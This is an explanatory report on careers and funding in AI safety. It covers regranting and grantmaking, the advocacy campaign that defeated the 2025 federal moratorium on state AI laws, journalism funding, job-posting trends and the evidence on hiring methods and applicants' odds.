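Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, describes how the research organisation Timaeus began. Manifund, where Richardson works, gives experts called "regrantors" budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to fund projects they choose. In late 2023, four regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues to find out whether a new approach to interpretability was worth pursuing. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS. Hoogland's team then founded Timaeus and raised more money, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hoogland says the first grant let them start months earlier and helped them persuade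 later funders. Richardson thinks they would probably have raised the later money anyway.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, had an audience before it received grants. Two people ran it part-time on $35,000 a year. Manifund regrantors gave it $37,000 in 2023 and 2024, partly because other donors were nervous about funding work on China. By 2025 it had a team of six, and its subscribers had risen from 26,000 to 51,000. It also received other funding, so it's hard to say how much of this growth was due to Manifund.

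Incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures support people who want to start an organisation. But incubators and funders usually want founders with some credibility in the field, which people mostly get through research fellowships. Zurek points out that this tends to exclude people who are better at running things than at research. Researchers then become chief executives without necessarily being good at management or strategy.

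New organisations often fail quickly. Some choose a project that turns out not to help anyone, and others run out of money. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, shut down in 2025 because it couldn't pay its staff, after five AI safety funders had turned it down. Nobody seems to have counted new AI safety organisations, but Zurek guesses that between 10 and a few dozen start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few achieve much.

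It is also unclear whether founders are scarce. Zurek found only anecdotes and general reasoning, and no incubator that had published information about a lack of promising applicants. There may be plenty of capable founders but too little money and support for them. Incubators could help settle this by publishing how many applicants they considered good enough, how many of those they rejected for lack of space, and how many of the organisations they supported still existed two years later.

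Some ideas don't need a new organisation. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, noticed that fellowships had a strong record in AI safety and suggested that IAPS run one for practical policy skills. IAPS had considered this before, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. As a think tank, IAPS already had staff, a bank account and a reputation, which a founder would have had to acquire.

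### Following a grant from start to finish

A grantmaker's work usually begins with sourcing, which means finding projects to fund. Hazell found the IAPS fellowship by looking for something the field lacked and then for an organisation that could provide it. Grantmakers also go to conferences, read new research and ask its authors what they would do with more money. Some publish a request for proposals, which can bring in 500 projects at once.

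The grantmaker then asks how useful the project would be if it went well, and whether the applicants could carry it out. To judge the usefulness of a policy fellowship, for example, the grantmaker might estimate how many fellows would have found policy jobs without it. AI safety grantmakers make fewer cost-effectiveness calculations than grantmakers in some other areas of philanthropy, and rely more on the results of similar grants, conversations with colleagues and their own judgement.

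Applicants have a reason to exaggerate, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. In an example from 80,000 Hours, based on several real cases, an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger-management training and seem to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count the earlier behaviour against the proposal and, if they fund it, how to find out whether the problem returns.

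If the grantmaker favours funding the applicant, they consider what conditions to attach. The grant might cover the whole organisation or one project, and might include more money if the recipient reaches certain targets. The grantmaker writes a recommendation that sets out the strength of the evidence and the main doubts, and a senior colleague or the donor usually has to approve it.

After making a grant, the grantmaker checks in with the recipient, from once a year to every other week. They may also help find board members or suggest a coach for a new chief executive. The hardest conversation often comes when the grant is due for renewal. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they had tried to warn a recipient about poor results, but the recipient was still shocked when the money stopped.

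### How much money there is

| Figure | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About $9 million in 2017 | All donations to AI safety | 80,000 Hours |
| Over $400 million in 2025 | Coefficient Giving only | Coefficient told 80,000 Hours, but had not published the figure by August 2026 |
| Over $1 billion in 2026 | Coefficient Giving only | Its plan, according to 80,000 Hours |
| Under $5 billion up to mid-2026 | All philanthropic funding for AI safety so far | Best guess by 80,000 Hours |
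| 30 to 60 people | AI safety grantmakers worldwide | Hazell's estimate, reported by Zurek |

Most of these figures come from one article, whose author used to work for Coefficient. The estimate of 30 to 60 grantmakers is even rougher than the others, because Hazell spent about 20 minutes on it. Even so, donations have clearly grown a great deal. The 2025 figure is 44 times the 2017 figure, and the true increase was larger because the 2017 figure covers the whole field while the 2025 figure covers only one funder.

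Much more money may be on the way. Nan Ransohoff estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once the two companies go public. The estimate covers donations to every cause, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety.

### What one more grantmaker adds

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, tells prospective grantmakers that they would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. He says that if Coefficient hired one fewer person, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

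Muehlhauser's figure is plausible, but it depends on Coefficient carrying out its plan. Dividing the planned $1 billion by 30 to 60 grantmakers gives $17 million to $33 million each. Some of those grantmakers work at other foundations, and if half work for Coefficient, each Coefficient grantmaker would handle $33 million to $67 million. The same calculation for 2025 gives only $13 million to $27 million. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient probably wouldn't move $30 million.

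However, an average is a poor guide to what one extra person would add. Some of the largest grants renew support for established organisations, and colleagues would make those anyway. A new person adds only the grants that nobody else would have had time to make. These could be worse than average, because other funders may have had good reasons to reject the projects. Junior grantmakers also need approval from senior colleagues, so if those colleagues are short of time too, hiring another junior could just lengthen the queue for approval.

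Money that waits for a year isn't lost either. A rough estimate of what the new grantmaker adds is

value added = money moved × share that would otherwise wait × share of value lost by waiting

Suppose a grantmaker moves $30 million, half of which would otherwise have gone out a year later, and a year's delay makes a grant 20% less useful. The grantmaker has added the equivalent of $3 million. If every delayed project would have collapsed, the figure would be $15 million.

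Catherine Brewer, a Coefficient grantmaker, describes seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a leading AI company to start an organisation. Both had other job offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if Coefficient had been slower. Timaeus, by contrast, would probably have started anyway, but several months later.

Muehlhauser's claim is therefore best read as describing how much money a person handles rather than how much good they do. Even $3 million a year would easily justify a salary, though, and Coefficient and other major funders say that a lack of staff limits what they give. They have been trying to fix this. Zurek reports that Longview Philanthropy, another funder, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled.

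### Should inexperienced people make these decisions?

Many AI safety grantmakers are early in their careers. Hazell, for example, took his first full-time job in the field at Coefficient after graduate school. 80,000 Hours, however, has suggested that people first gain experience in AI safety, perhaps even as managers at an AI company.

Critics worry most about grants for AI policy. They argue that grantmakers who have never worked in advocacy tend to favour research, which they understand better. They also say that hardly any of these grantmakers have worked for traditional foundations, which commonly score every application against published criteria. Without such scores, a rejected applicant can't tell what to improve, and a grantmaker may fund whatever feels familiar. One of these critics is the former director of the Center for AI Policy, who had an obvious reason to be unhappy with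 the funders because Coefficient had rejected the group. But Coefficient's rejection letter gave only general reasons, with no scores or targets.

An AI governance grantmaker gave Zurek three replies. The first was that senior people in AI safety are so scarce that moving one into grantmaking could do more harm than good. The second was that hardly anyone has both experience and the right values, and a young person who shares the funder's aims is usually a better choice than an experienced outsider. The third was that people learn less from advocacy than it seems, because even advocates seldom find out which of their actions worked. Zurek points out that this grantmaker also started young.

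The first reply is a good reason not to take senior people from elsewhere in AI safety, but it doesn't apply to experienced grantmakers from other fields. The second may be true, but the grantmaker offered no figures on how the outsiders performed. The third is only partly right. Advocates may never learn whether a law made AI safer, but they learn whether a legislator's office takes a group seriously, which grantmakers also have to judge. If feedback is that poor, junior grantmakers will also struggle to learn from their mistakes.

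Funders have a better argument against rigid scoring, which is that groups could game it. If funders counted meetings with legislators, for example, groups could arrange lots of pointless ones. Critics respond that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and let grantmakers overrule the total if they explain why. This seems worth trying, since it would cost little compared with the sums involved and would help inexperienced grantmakers most. Foundations could also compare how grants by junior and senior staff turned out, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a success.

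Regranting avoids some of the problem, because people can recommend grants without leaving their jobs. Manifund's regrantors have included Hubinger, Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd, who all know technical research well. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, knew far more about Hoogland's ability than a stranger would have, but a former mentor may also find it harder to say no. Manifund publishes its regrants, so other funders can at least see who supported a project and why.

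## Advocacy, communications and journalism

Critics say AI safety grantmakers fund research too readily and advocacy too little. AI safety leaders seem to agree. In a survey cited in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, they considered advocacy the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

### Working for a cause or for readers

Lobbyists, whom nonprofits often call government affairs staff, meet legislators and their aides and negotiate over the wording of bills. Organisers get large numbers of people to phone their representatives, join a protest or boycott a product. Communications staff write press releases, make videos and persuade journalists to cover a subject. All of them work for a cause, so they choose which facts to emphasise.

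Journalists work for their readers. If a campaign group exaggerates how many people phoned the Senate, its press officer might quietly stop using the number, but a reporter who finds out should publish the correct one, even if she supports the campaign. Someone who would hate to publish that correction is probably better suited to advocacy.

Advocacy groups particularly want people who have worked for a legislator or on an election campaign. 80,000 Hours also recommends experience in public relations, law, journalism or campaigning on other issues, such as animal welfare. Some advocates told 80,000 Hours that applicants overestimate how much technical expertise they need. One expert would rather newcomers meet 50 people in Washington than write 50 pages. There are still few jobs, and no established fellowship leads to them, so 80,000 Hours suggests that people without relevant experience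 first spend a year in a related job.

### How the moratorium on state AI laws failed

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Technology companies and White House advisers argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American firms and help China. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that opposition to the ban picked up only after the House vote.

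The Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but every provision must affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants, which states could receive only if they stopped regulating AI. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. Advocacy groups warned that states could also lose their share of an older $42 billion broadband fund, and the official who rules on Senate procedure then reopened her decision to allow the ban. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the revised text put the older money at risk only for states that took some of the new money.

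The opponents, who had little else in common, included child-safety groups, trade unions, artists, AI safety nonprofits and conservatives who wanted to protect states' rights. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors were also opposed. A coalition this varied is easier to build against a bill than for one, because its members don't have to agree on an alternative.

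If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, its opponents needed four Republican votes. The most outspoken Republican against the ban was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but on Sunday 29 June she made a deal with Cruz. The deal cut the ban to five years and made exceptions for laws on child safety and artists' rights over their own likeness.

That night the legal think tank LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exceptions might not work, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* Even an exempt law couldn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could argue in court that almost any law did so. On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. A coalition of 140 groups, including Encode, made the same argument in an open letter. Steve Bannon, a right-wing podcaster, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called Blackburn's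 office. She abandoned the deal that evening and joined Democrats in proposing to remove the ban entirely. Early on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

Obsolete and CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) identify some of the people and organisations that opposed the moratorium as part of their work. The table also includes the lawyers and press officers who responded to Blackburn's deal.

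| Paid work | Example from the campaign |
|---|---|
| Government affairs | Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, had been a Senate aide for two decades and had worked on the majority leader's 2004 campaign |
| Coalition building | Demand Progress, a technology policy nonprofit, organised more than 140 groups |
| Legal research | LawAI analysed the new text within hours |
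| Media relations | The Consumer Federation of America issued a press release about the deal the next day |
| Grassroots organising | Public Citizen, a consumer group, employed a "democracy organizing manager" |
| Political consulting | A consultant advised groups that opposed the ban |

Volunteers made many of the calls. The forum post *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose* gave them a script for asking senators to object on procedural grounds. One reader advised callers to talk about the harm the ban would do, since even its supporters already knew about the procedural problem. A good organiser would have caught this weakness before sending out the script.

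### How much credit advocates deserve

The 99 to 1 vote makes the victory look more decisive than it was. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* points out that once the ban was certain to fail, nobody wanted to be on record supporting it. Even Cruz voted to remove it. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) reports that Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, may have done so by mistake.

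The contest was over a few Republican votes. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly asked for the ban's removal before the deal, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the final amendment. These four and the Democrats would have been just enough to remove the ban. If Blackburn had kept her deal with Cruz, the ban's opponents would have needed another Republican, so persuading her to drop it could well have decided the outcome.

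It is much harder to say who persuaded her. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reports that she mainly wanted to protect Tennessee's AI laws and pass her own bill on children's online safety. Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* mostly credits conservatives, including Davis, who said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Davis had also gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators.

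LawAI's analysis and the conservatives' calls arrived within a day of each other, so no one can separate their effects. Each may also have strengthened the other, since angry calls are more persuasive when a lawyer has just found a loophole. Advocates as a whole probably made a difference, but AI safety groups were a small part of the coalition, and their contribution is unknown.

The value of the victory is also uncertain, because states could have refused the grants and continued to regulate. Obsolete calculates that Montana's total broadband funding equals 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. New York could therefore have refused much more easily, and its RAISE Act might have survived the ban. The campaign also had a downside, because Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal frustrated people in both parties, and Axios's sources thought it might make her child-safety bill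 harder to pass.

Supporters of a ban tried again later in 2025 and lost to much the same coalition, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed changing the leading House bill so that stronger state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. This work may frustrate people who like to finish a project and move on.

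Some people work on these issues for many years. Alan Butler, who leads the case against overriding state laws for the privacy group EPIC, joined the group in 2011 and used to run its litigation. His opponent Matt Schruers left private legal practice in 2005 for the technology trade group he now runs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

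### Negotiating with insiders or pressing for a halt

Encode, a youth-led American group, works mainly through legislatures and courts. It helped pass California's SB 53 and filed a court brief warning about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. It needs lawyers, lobbyists and people who can hold a coalition together, all of whom have to accept compromises. The governor vetoed an earlier California bill that Encode supported, and the sponsors of SB 53 dropped a requirement for outside audits so that the bill could advance.

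ControlAI, which began in Britain, wants an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and sends staff to brief legislators. It therefore needs people who can calmly explain an alarming idea to politicians who have never heard it. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. It has few paid jobs and relies heavily on volunteers and public protests, so the most useful skills there are recruiting, running local groups and speaking in public.

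Working at Encode gives someone contacts and experience that other policy employers value, perhaps including AI companies. Publicly demanding a halt would probably make it harder to join a frontier AI company, or a civil service that expects its staff to be politically neutral. There seems to be no data on how often this happens. 80,000 Hours says it's typically easier to move from government into advocacy than the other way round, so it usually makes sense for someone who wants to do both to start in government.

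Moderate groups also attract opposition. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind Encode's criticism. Encode denied that he was and called the subpoena intimidation.

A position that seems extreme now may not seem extreme later. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Politicians are more cautious about stopping AI development. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that candidates in the 2026 elections were quicker than likely presidential contenders to support ideas such as a pause on new data centres. But local opposition to data centres has many causes, so it doesn't show that campaigns about catastrophic risk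 are working.

### What campaigns have measured

ControlAI counts the politicians who support its statements. The Guardian reported that by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. This is an achievement for a small group, but the count doesn't show how many of the parliamentarians already agreed or how they would vote on a bill.

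The best evidence on protests comes from other movements. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009, comparing places where it rained that day with places that stayed dry. Dry places had bigger rallies and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Rain is close to random, so the rallies themselves probably caused much of the difference. But the Tea Party had a major party ready to take up its demands, and PauseAI does not have one. No similar study of AI protests seems to exist.

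Video makers can count their viewers. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen went beyond viewer counts to compare channels in *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025). They multiplied each channel's total minutes watched by their own ratings of its audience and message, then divided by its cost. This is a reasonable way to compare channels, but it depends on the ratings and can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

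### Getting into journalism

Many print and online journalists start as interns or junior reporters, often after working on a student newspaper. In 80,000 Hours' *Journalism*, Cody Fenwick advises against an expensive master's degree, since employers rarely require one. People without published work can write a blog, then pitch ideas to small outlets. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who writes Obsolete, recommends following each outlet's pitching instructions. He also suggests sending an idea rather than a finished article, because editors usually want to help shape the piece.

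Editors normally choose what new reporters cover, but a reporter who becomes an expert on AI gradually gets more freedom because the editor comes to rely on their judgement. The pace can be demanding. In 2019 Kelsey Piper, then at Vox, sent her editor about three ideas on most days and published around four articles a week.

Journalism pays poorly compared with other work in AI safety. The median American journalist earned $48,370 in 2021, and the government expected the number of jobs to fall by 9% over the following decade. Freelancers often need another source of income. Journalists' skills transfer well to communications, research and advocacy, but a reporter who leaves to campaign on AI may struggle to return to covering it, because editors and readers could doubt their neutrality.

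### Who pays for reporting on AI

The Tarbell Fellowship helps early-career journalists specialise in AI by training them and paying for placements in newsrooms, which have included NBC News and Time. The charity Training for Good started the fellowship. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism now runs it and also publishes Transformer. The Center's donors have included Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the organisations that an AI safety reporter would cover.

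Tarbell's main safeguard against donor influence is that the host newsroom's editors control fellows' stories. Tarbell says its funders have no say in coverage. Other nonprofit newsrooms have similar rules. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, requires its members to adopt a policy on editorial independence and to name donors who give $5,000 or more a year.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that a few wealthy donors have paid for much of the attention that AI's most extreme risks receive. A donor can have this effect without giving any orders, as with the Horizon fellows in Congress. If a journalism programme prefers applicants who worry about catastrophe, they will probably write more stories about it.

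Supporters can reply that ordinary funding also distorts coverage. Fenwick notes that outlets which depend on advertising or subscriptions chase readers' attention, often with dramatic stories that don't matter much. Many newsrooms also couldn't afford an AI specialist without help, and would have to rely more on what AI companies tell them. These are good reasons to accept the money, but they don't answer the complaint about which subjects get covered. Newsrooms could disclose the funding on every relevant article. Researchers could test the complaint by comparing fellows' stories with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, without knowing who wrote which.

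A journalist's influence is hard to measure too. Piper estimated that her median article had 15,000 to 20,000 readers and that 100,000 would be a very good result. A story with 2,000 readers could matter more if one of them was drafting a bill. Fenwick struggled to find systematic studies of journalism's impact, but there is at least one good experiment. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 mostly small American outlets for *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* (2017). Groups of outlets published stories on the same subject, such as immigration or climate, in weeks the researchers chose at random. Over the week, the stories produced extra social media posts on the subject equal to about 63% of a normal day's total. Even small outlets can evidently get people talking, though the experiment didn't test whether any law changed.

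## Openings, applicants and hiring

Nobody publishes a complete count of job openings in AI safety. The available figures come from a social network, a careers nonprofit and a small survey of employers' hiring systems, and each covers a different set of jobs.

### How fast the number of jobs is growing

LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, announced the 91% rise in AI safety jobs at a company conference in late September 2026. Segye Ilbo describes it as a rise in demand for staff, while Exame and InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) describe it as a rise in vacancies. None of them gives the number of jobs, so the absolute increase is unclear.

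InternetUA's examples of AI safety jobs include a child and family safety policy strategist at Google and a compliance programme manager at Meta, which fits LinkedIn's apparently loose use of the term. AI jobs in general are also growing quickly, with vacancies for specialists who install AI systems for customers up 226% over the same period.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) covers only jobs that the organisation's staff think could help reduce the largest risks from AI. The 80,000 Hours job board listed an average of 63 of these jobs a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Monthly listings climbed during 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. Some of the increase may have come from staff getting better at finding jobs. Staff also know nonprofits best, so they may miss openings at companies and in government.

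Zurek analyzed 3,654 AI vacancies posted on the same board between March 2023 and March 2026, which allows a rough estimate for the period after 2024. At the monthly averages above, about 1,900 would have appeared by the end of 2024, leaving about 1,750 for the next 15 months. That is nearly 120 a month, about 12% more than in 2024. This estimate assumes that both counts define an AI job in the same way, and it misses any surge after March 2026. Still, it gives little reason to think that jobs aimed at severe risks have nearly doubled.

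Counting advertisements can also mislead because some stay up for years. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), by the job-alert service FirstIn, found in August that OpenAI's advertisement for a researcher in robustness and safety training had been up for 3.2 years, and its advertisement for an alignment researcher for two years. FirstIn suggests that this may reflect high standards or unattractive pay, but a large company may also use one permanent advertisement to hire many people.

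### Few openings for beginners

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted the jobs listed on the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Of the 69 jobs, 46% had senior titles, such as director or chief of staff, and only 6%, about four jobs, were open to beginners. A job counted as open to beginners if its title included a word like "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asked for no more than two years' experience. Only 11 advertisements stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median among them was four.

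The sample is small, comes from a single day, and leaves out organisations without a public feed of their vacancies. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs might also suit a talented beginner. The share of jobs for beginners on Anthropic's board was nearly the same, though most of the jobs there aren't in safety.

80,000 Hours also found few entry-level jobs. Most of the AI jobs it listed in 2023 and 2024 were for junior or mid-career people, but it defines "junior" as one to four years' experience. A job that asks for three years would count as junior on its board but as closed to beginners in the June count. Both sources warn that employers often fill senior jobs without advertising them, so the real demand for experienced people is probably higher than either count shows.

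Beginners also have trouble finding jobs outside AI safety. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* (2026) reports that LinkedIn found entry-level hiring in the United States fell 6% in the three months to February 2026, compared with a year earlier.

### Why employers report shortages when hundreds apply

METR founder Beth Barnes wants to make its team of 35 many times larger. She told Business Insider that METR could raise the money but couldn't find enough suitable people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Meanwhile, in 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, a hiring manager describes having 500 applications to read.

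The main explanation is that employers are short of experienced researchers, supervisors and senior managers, and most applicants don't have that experience. More applications from beginners won't fix this shortage.

The number of applications also exaggerates the number of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 jobs are open. If each person applies for 30 jobs, the average job attracts 300 applications, even though there are only ten people per job. Shapero, LinkedIn's CEO, says that job seekers across the whole market send 30% more applications than before the pandemic, and that it has become harder to know who can do the work (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). More applications therefore don't prove that employers have more good people to choose from.

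Employers may also be looking in the wrong places. Zurek wrote in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the community. When a reader questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they don't share a job title or a professional network. Another reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in fieldbuilding, and that many of their networks are on sites like LinkedIn. An employer could test this objection at little cost by advertising through those movements.

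An employer that says it can't find enough people is more convincing if it has tried paying more, training people or sponsoring visas. METR, for example, offers salaries of up to $503,000.

### More fellows than openings

Zurek writes that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. The acceptance rates come from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished at the time, and Zurek gives no source for the number of fellows. Readers can't check which programmes Zurek included or whether someone who completes two fellowships counts twice. The low acceptance rates are believable, since GovAI and IAPS report accepting about one applicant in 200.

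If the estimate is right, fellows outnumber advertised jobs. At 120 a month, 80,000 Hours would list about 1,400 AI jobs a year, most for people with experience. Some fellows will return to university, start organisations or get unadvertised jobs. Many of the rest will compete for the same few openings, which is why another fellowship is a common next step.

Fellowships also reject people who could have done well. Spending five minutes on each of GovAI's 18,000 applications would take one person 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Similar programmes can also have different criteria, so someone MATS rejects may suit Astra, another research fellowship. Zurek suggests that organisers tell strong runners-up how close they came and let them go straight to the interview stage of a similar programme. Organisers could also share a database of promising candidates who agree to be listed. These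 changes would take little effort and spare applicants from starting again each time.

### A hiring round from start to finish

A typical hiring round begins with **screening**, when someone reads the CVs and short written answers. The hiring manager at 80,000 Hours says they move on quickly from applications that don't stand out, and is certain that some of these came from people who deserved an interview. Putting the most relevant work first can help. Zurek reports that fellowship staff mostly distrust AI for reviewing CVs, except to reject obvious mismatches, though MATS has used it to score some applicants.

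Applicants who pass the initial screening usually do a **work test**, a sample of the job's work. A policy applicant might have two hours to summarise a bill for a minister, and an engineer might have to find out why an experiment gives the wrong result. Graders can reduce bias by hiding names and agreeing in advance what a good answer contains. If applicants work at home, the employer should say whether they may use AI.

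In a structured **interview**, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score each answer. An unstructured interview is closer to a conversation. Some employers then offer a paid **trial** of a few days or weeks, which shows how a person responds to feedback. Employers usually check **references** last, asking former managers or colleagues what the candidate was like to work with.

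Psychologists have studied how well these steps predict job performance. The best-known summary is Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). Sackett and colleagues (2022) later argued that such estimates were often too high because researchers had overcorrected for being able to observe only the people who were hired. The table gives the correlation between each measure and later performance, where 0 means the measure has no predictive value and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The last column converts the newest figure into the chance that the higher-rated of two applicants would do the job better, assuming that ratings and performance both follow a bell curve.

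| Measure | 1998 | 2022 | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Trial | 0.44 | – | 65% |
| References | 0.26 | – | 58% |

The figures for trials and references are the older ones, so they may be too high. The trials also typically lasted six months or more, so they resemble a long fellowship more than a trial week. All the figures are averages from ordinary jobs, and no AI safety employer seems to have published a similar study of its own hiring. The figures fit Zurek's remark that even the best methods correlate only moderately with performance. They also suggest that replacing informal chats with structured interviews would be an easy improvement.

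### What a test lets through

Suppose that 300 people apply for a job and ten of them would do it well. The employer uses a test that passes 80% of the good applicants and 5% of the others:

good applicants who pass = 10 × 0.80 = 8

poor applicants who pass = 290 × 0.05 = 14.5

Of the 22 or 23 people who pass, only 36% would do the job well. The test is rarely wrong about an applicant, but so many applicants are unsuitable that even a small error rate lets through more unsuitable people than suitable ones. If only three of the 300 applicants were suitable, the share of suitable people among those who pass would fall to about 14%. Most people hired on the test alone would be unsuitable, so the employer needs an interview as well. If the interview passes 75% of the remaining suitable applicants and 20% of the others, it leaves six suitable applicants and about three unsuitable ones.

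Real tests are much less accurate than this one. With a correlation of 0.33, a test that passed the top 22 or 23 of the 300 would let through only two or three of the ten best applicants. Passing the top 100 would keep about six of them but leave the employer with 100 people to interview. Employers that are short of time set a high pass mark and unknowingly reject most of the good applicants, which may account for some of the shortage they report.

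Employers still have a good reason to be strict, since one bad hire in a team of five can take up a large part of a manager's week. But they notice bad hires more easily than mistaken rejections, because they never see the work a rejected applicant would have done. They can learn more about these mistakes by interviewing a few people who narrowly failed the test and checking whether they do worse than those who passed.

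### The applicant's odds

An applicant with a 3% chance at each of 20 jobs might calculate the chance of at least one offer as

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

This is correct only if the results are independent, and they aren't, because the applicant sends similar CVs, has the same gaps in experience and names the same referees each time. If one employer rejects the applicant for lack of research experience, the others probably will too.

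Suppose instead that one applicant in five has an 11% chance at each job and the other four each have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%. Over 20 applications, the strong applicant has a 90% chance of at least one offer, while each of the others has an 18% chance. The average chance of an offer is then about 33%, which matches neither group's chance and is well below the 46% that applies when everyone has a 3% chance at each job.

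Rejections are therefore evidence of how strong an applicant is. In this example, someone who doesn't know which group they belong to should start by assuming a 20% chance of being a strong applicant. After ten rejections, that falls to about 8%. Finding out what is going wrong would then make more sense than sending another ten identical applications. People who never get past screening may need a clearer CV or more relevant experience, while those who fail work tests need to practise the work. Someone who reaches several final interviews has good reason to keep applying.

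Timing makes it harder to send 20 good applications. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) notes that most programmes recruit once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. Many winter programmes had stopped accepting applications by October. Nearly all of them have a form for registering interest, which Larkin recommends filling in when nothing is open.

### Referrals

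A referral gives the employer a trusted colleague's opinion of an applicant before the tests begin. That colleague may also tell the applicant about unadvertised jobs. 80,000 Hours advises applicants to find people who can vouch for their abilities. Zurek thinks personal connections are the most promising route for generalists, since most fellowships choose people for their research skills.

The best evidence on referrals comes from outside the field. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks and colleagues, 2015) covers nine large firms in call centres, trucking and high technology. Referred applicants were more likely to get the job, although their skills were similar to other applicants'. Once hired, they were about as productive as other hires on most measures, but much less likely to leave. Employers therefore benefit from referrals, but a referred applicant can also beat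 an equally capable one who doesn't know anybody there.

People mostly recommend those they have met, often at the same universities, events and offices. The Astra Fellowship brought Zurek to the San Francisco Bay Area for six months and provided a mentor and contacts, and Zurek can't imagine becoming a fieldbuilder from outside the community without something similar.

Employers can keep the useful part of a referral by asking the referring colleague for specific evidence and giving every candidate the same work test. Applicants without contacts can try the programmes on Larkin's map, which are free or funded and don't require a referral. Most don't require a doctorate or machine learning publications either.

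### Location, visas and who is shut out

Many jobs are tied to a few cities. Zurek notes that people working on US policy usually need to spend a lot of time in Washington, and that EU policy jobs are mostly in Brussels. Technical jobs cluster around San Francisco and London. One reader of Zurek's review complained that discussions of talent ignore most of the world and that the few opportunities open to everyone are for technical people.

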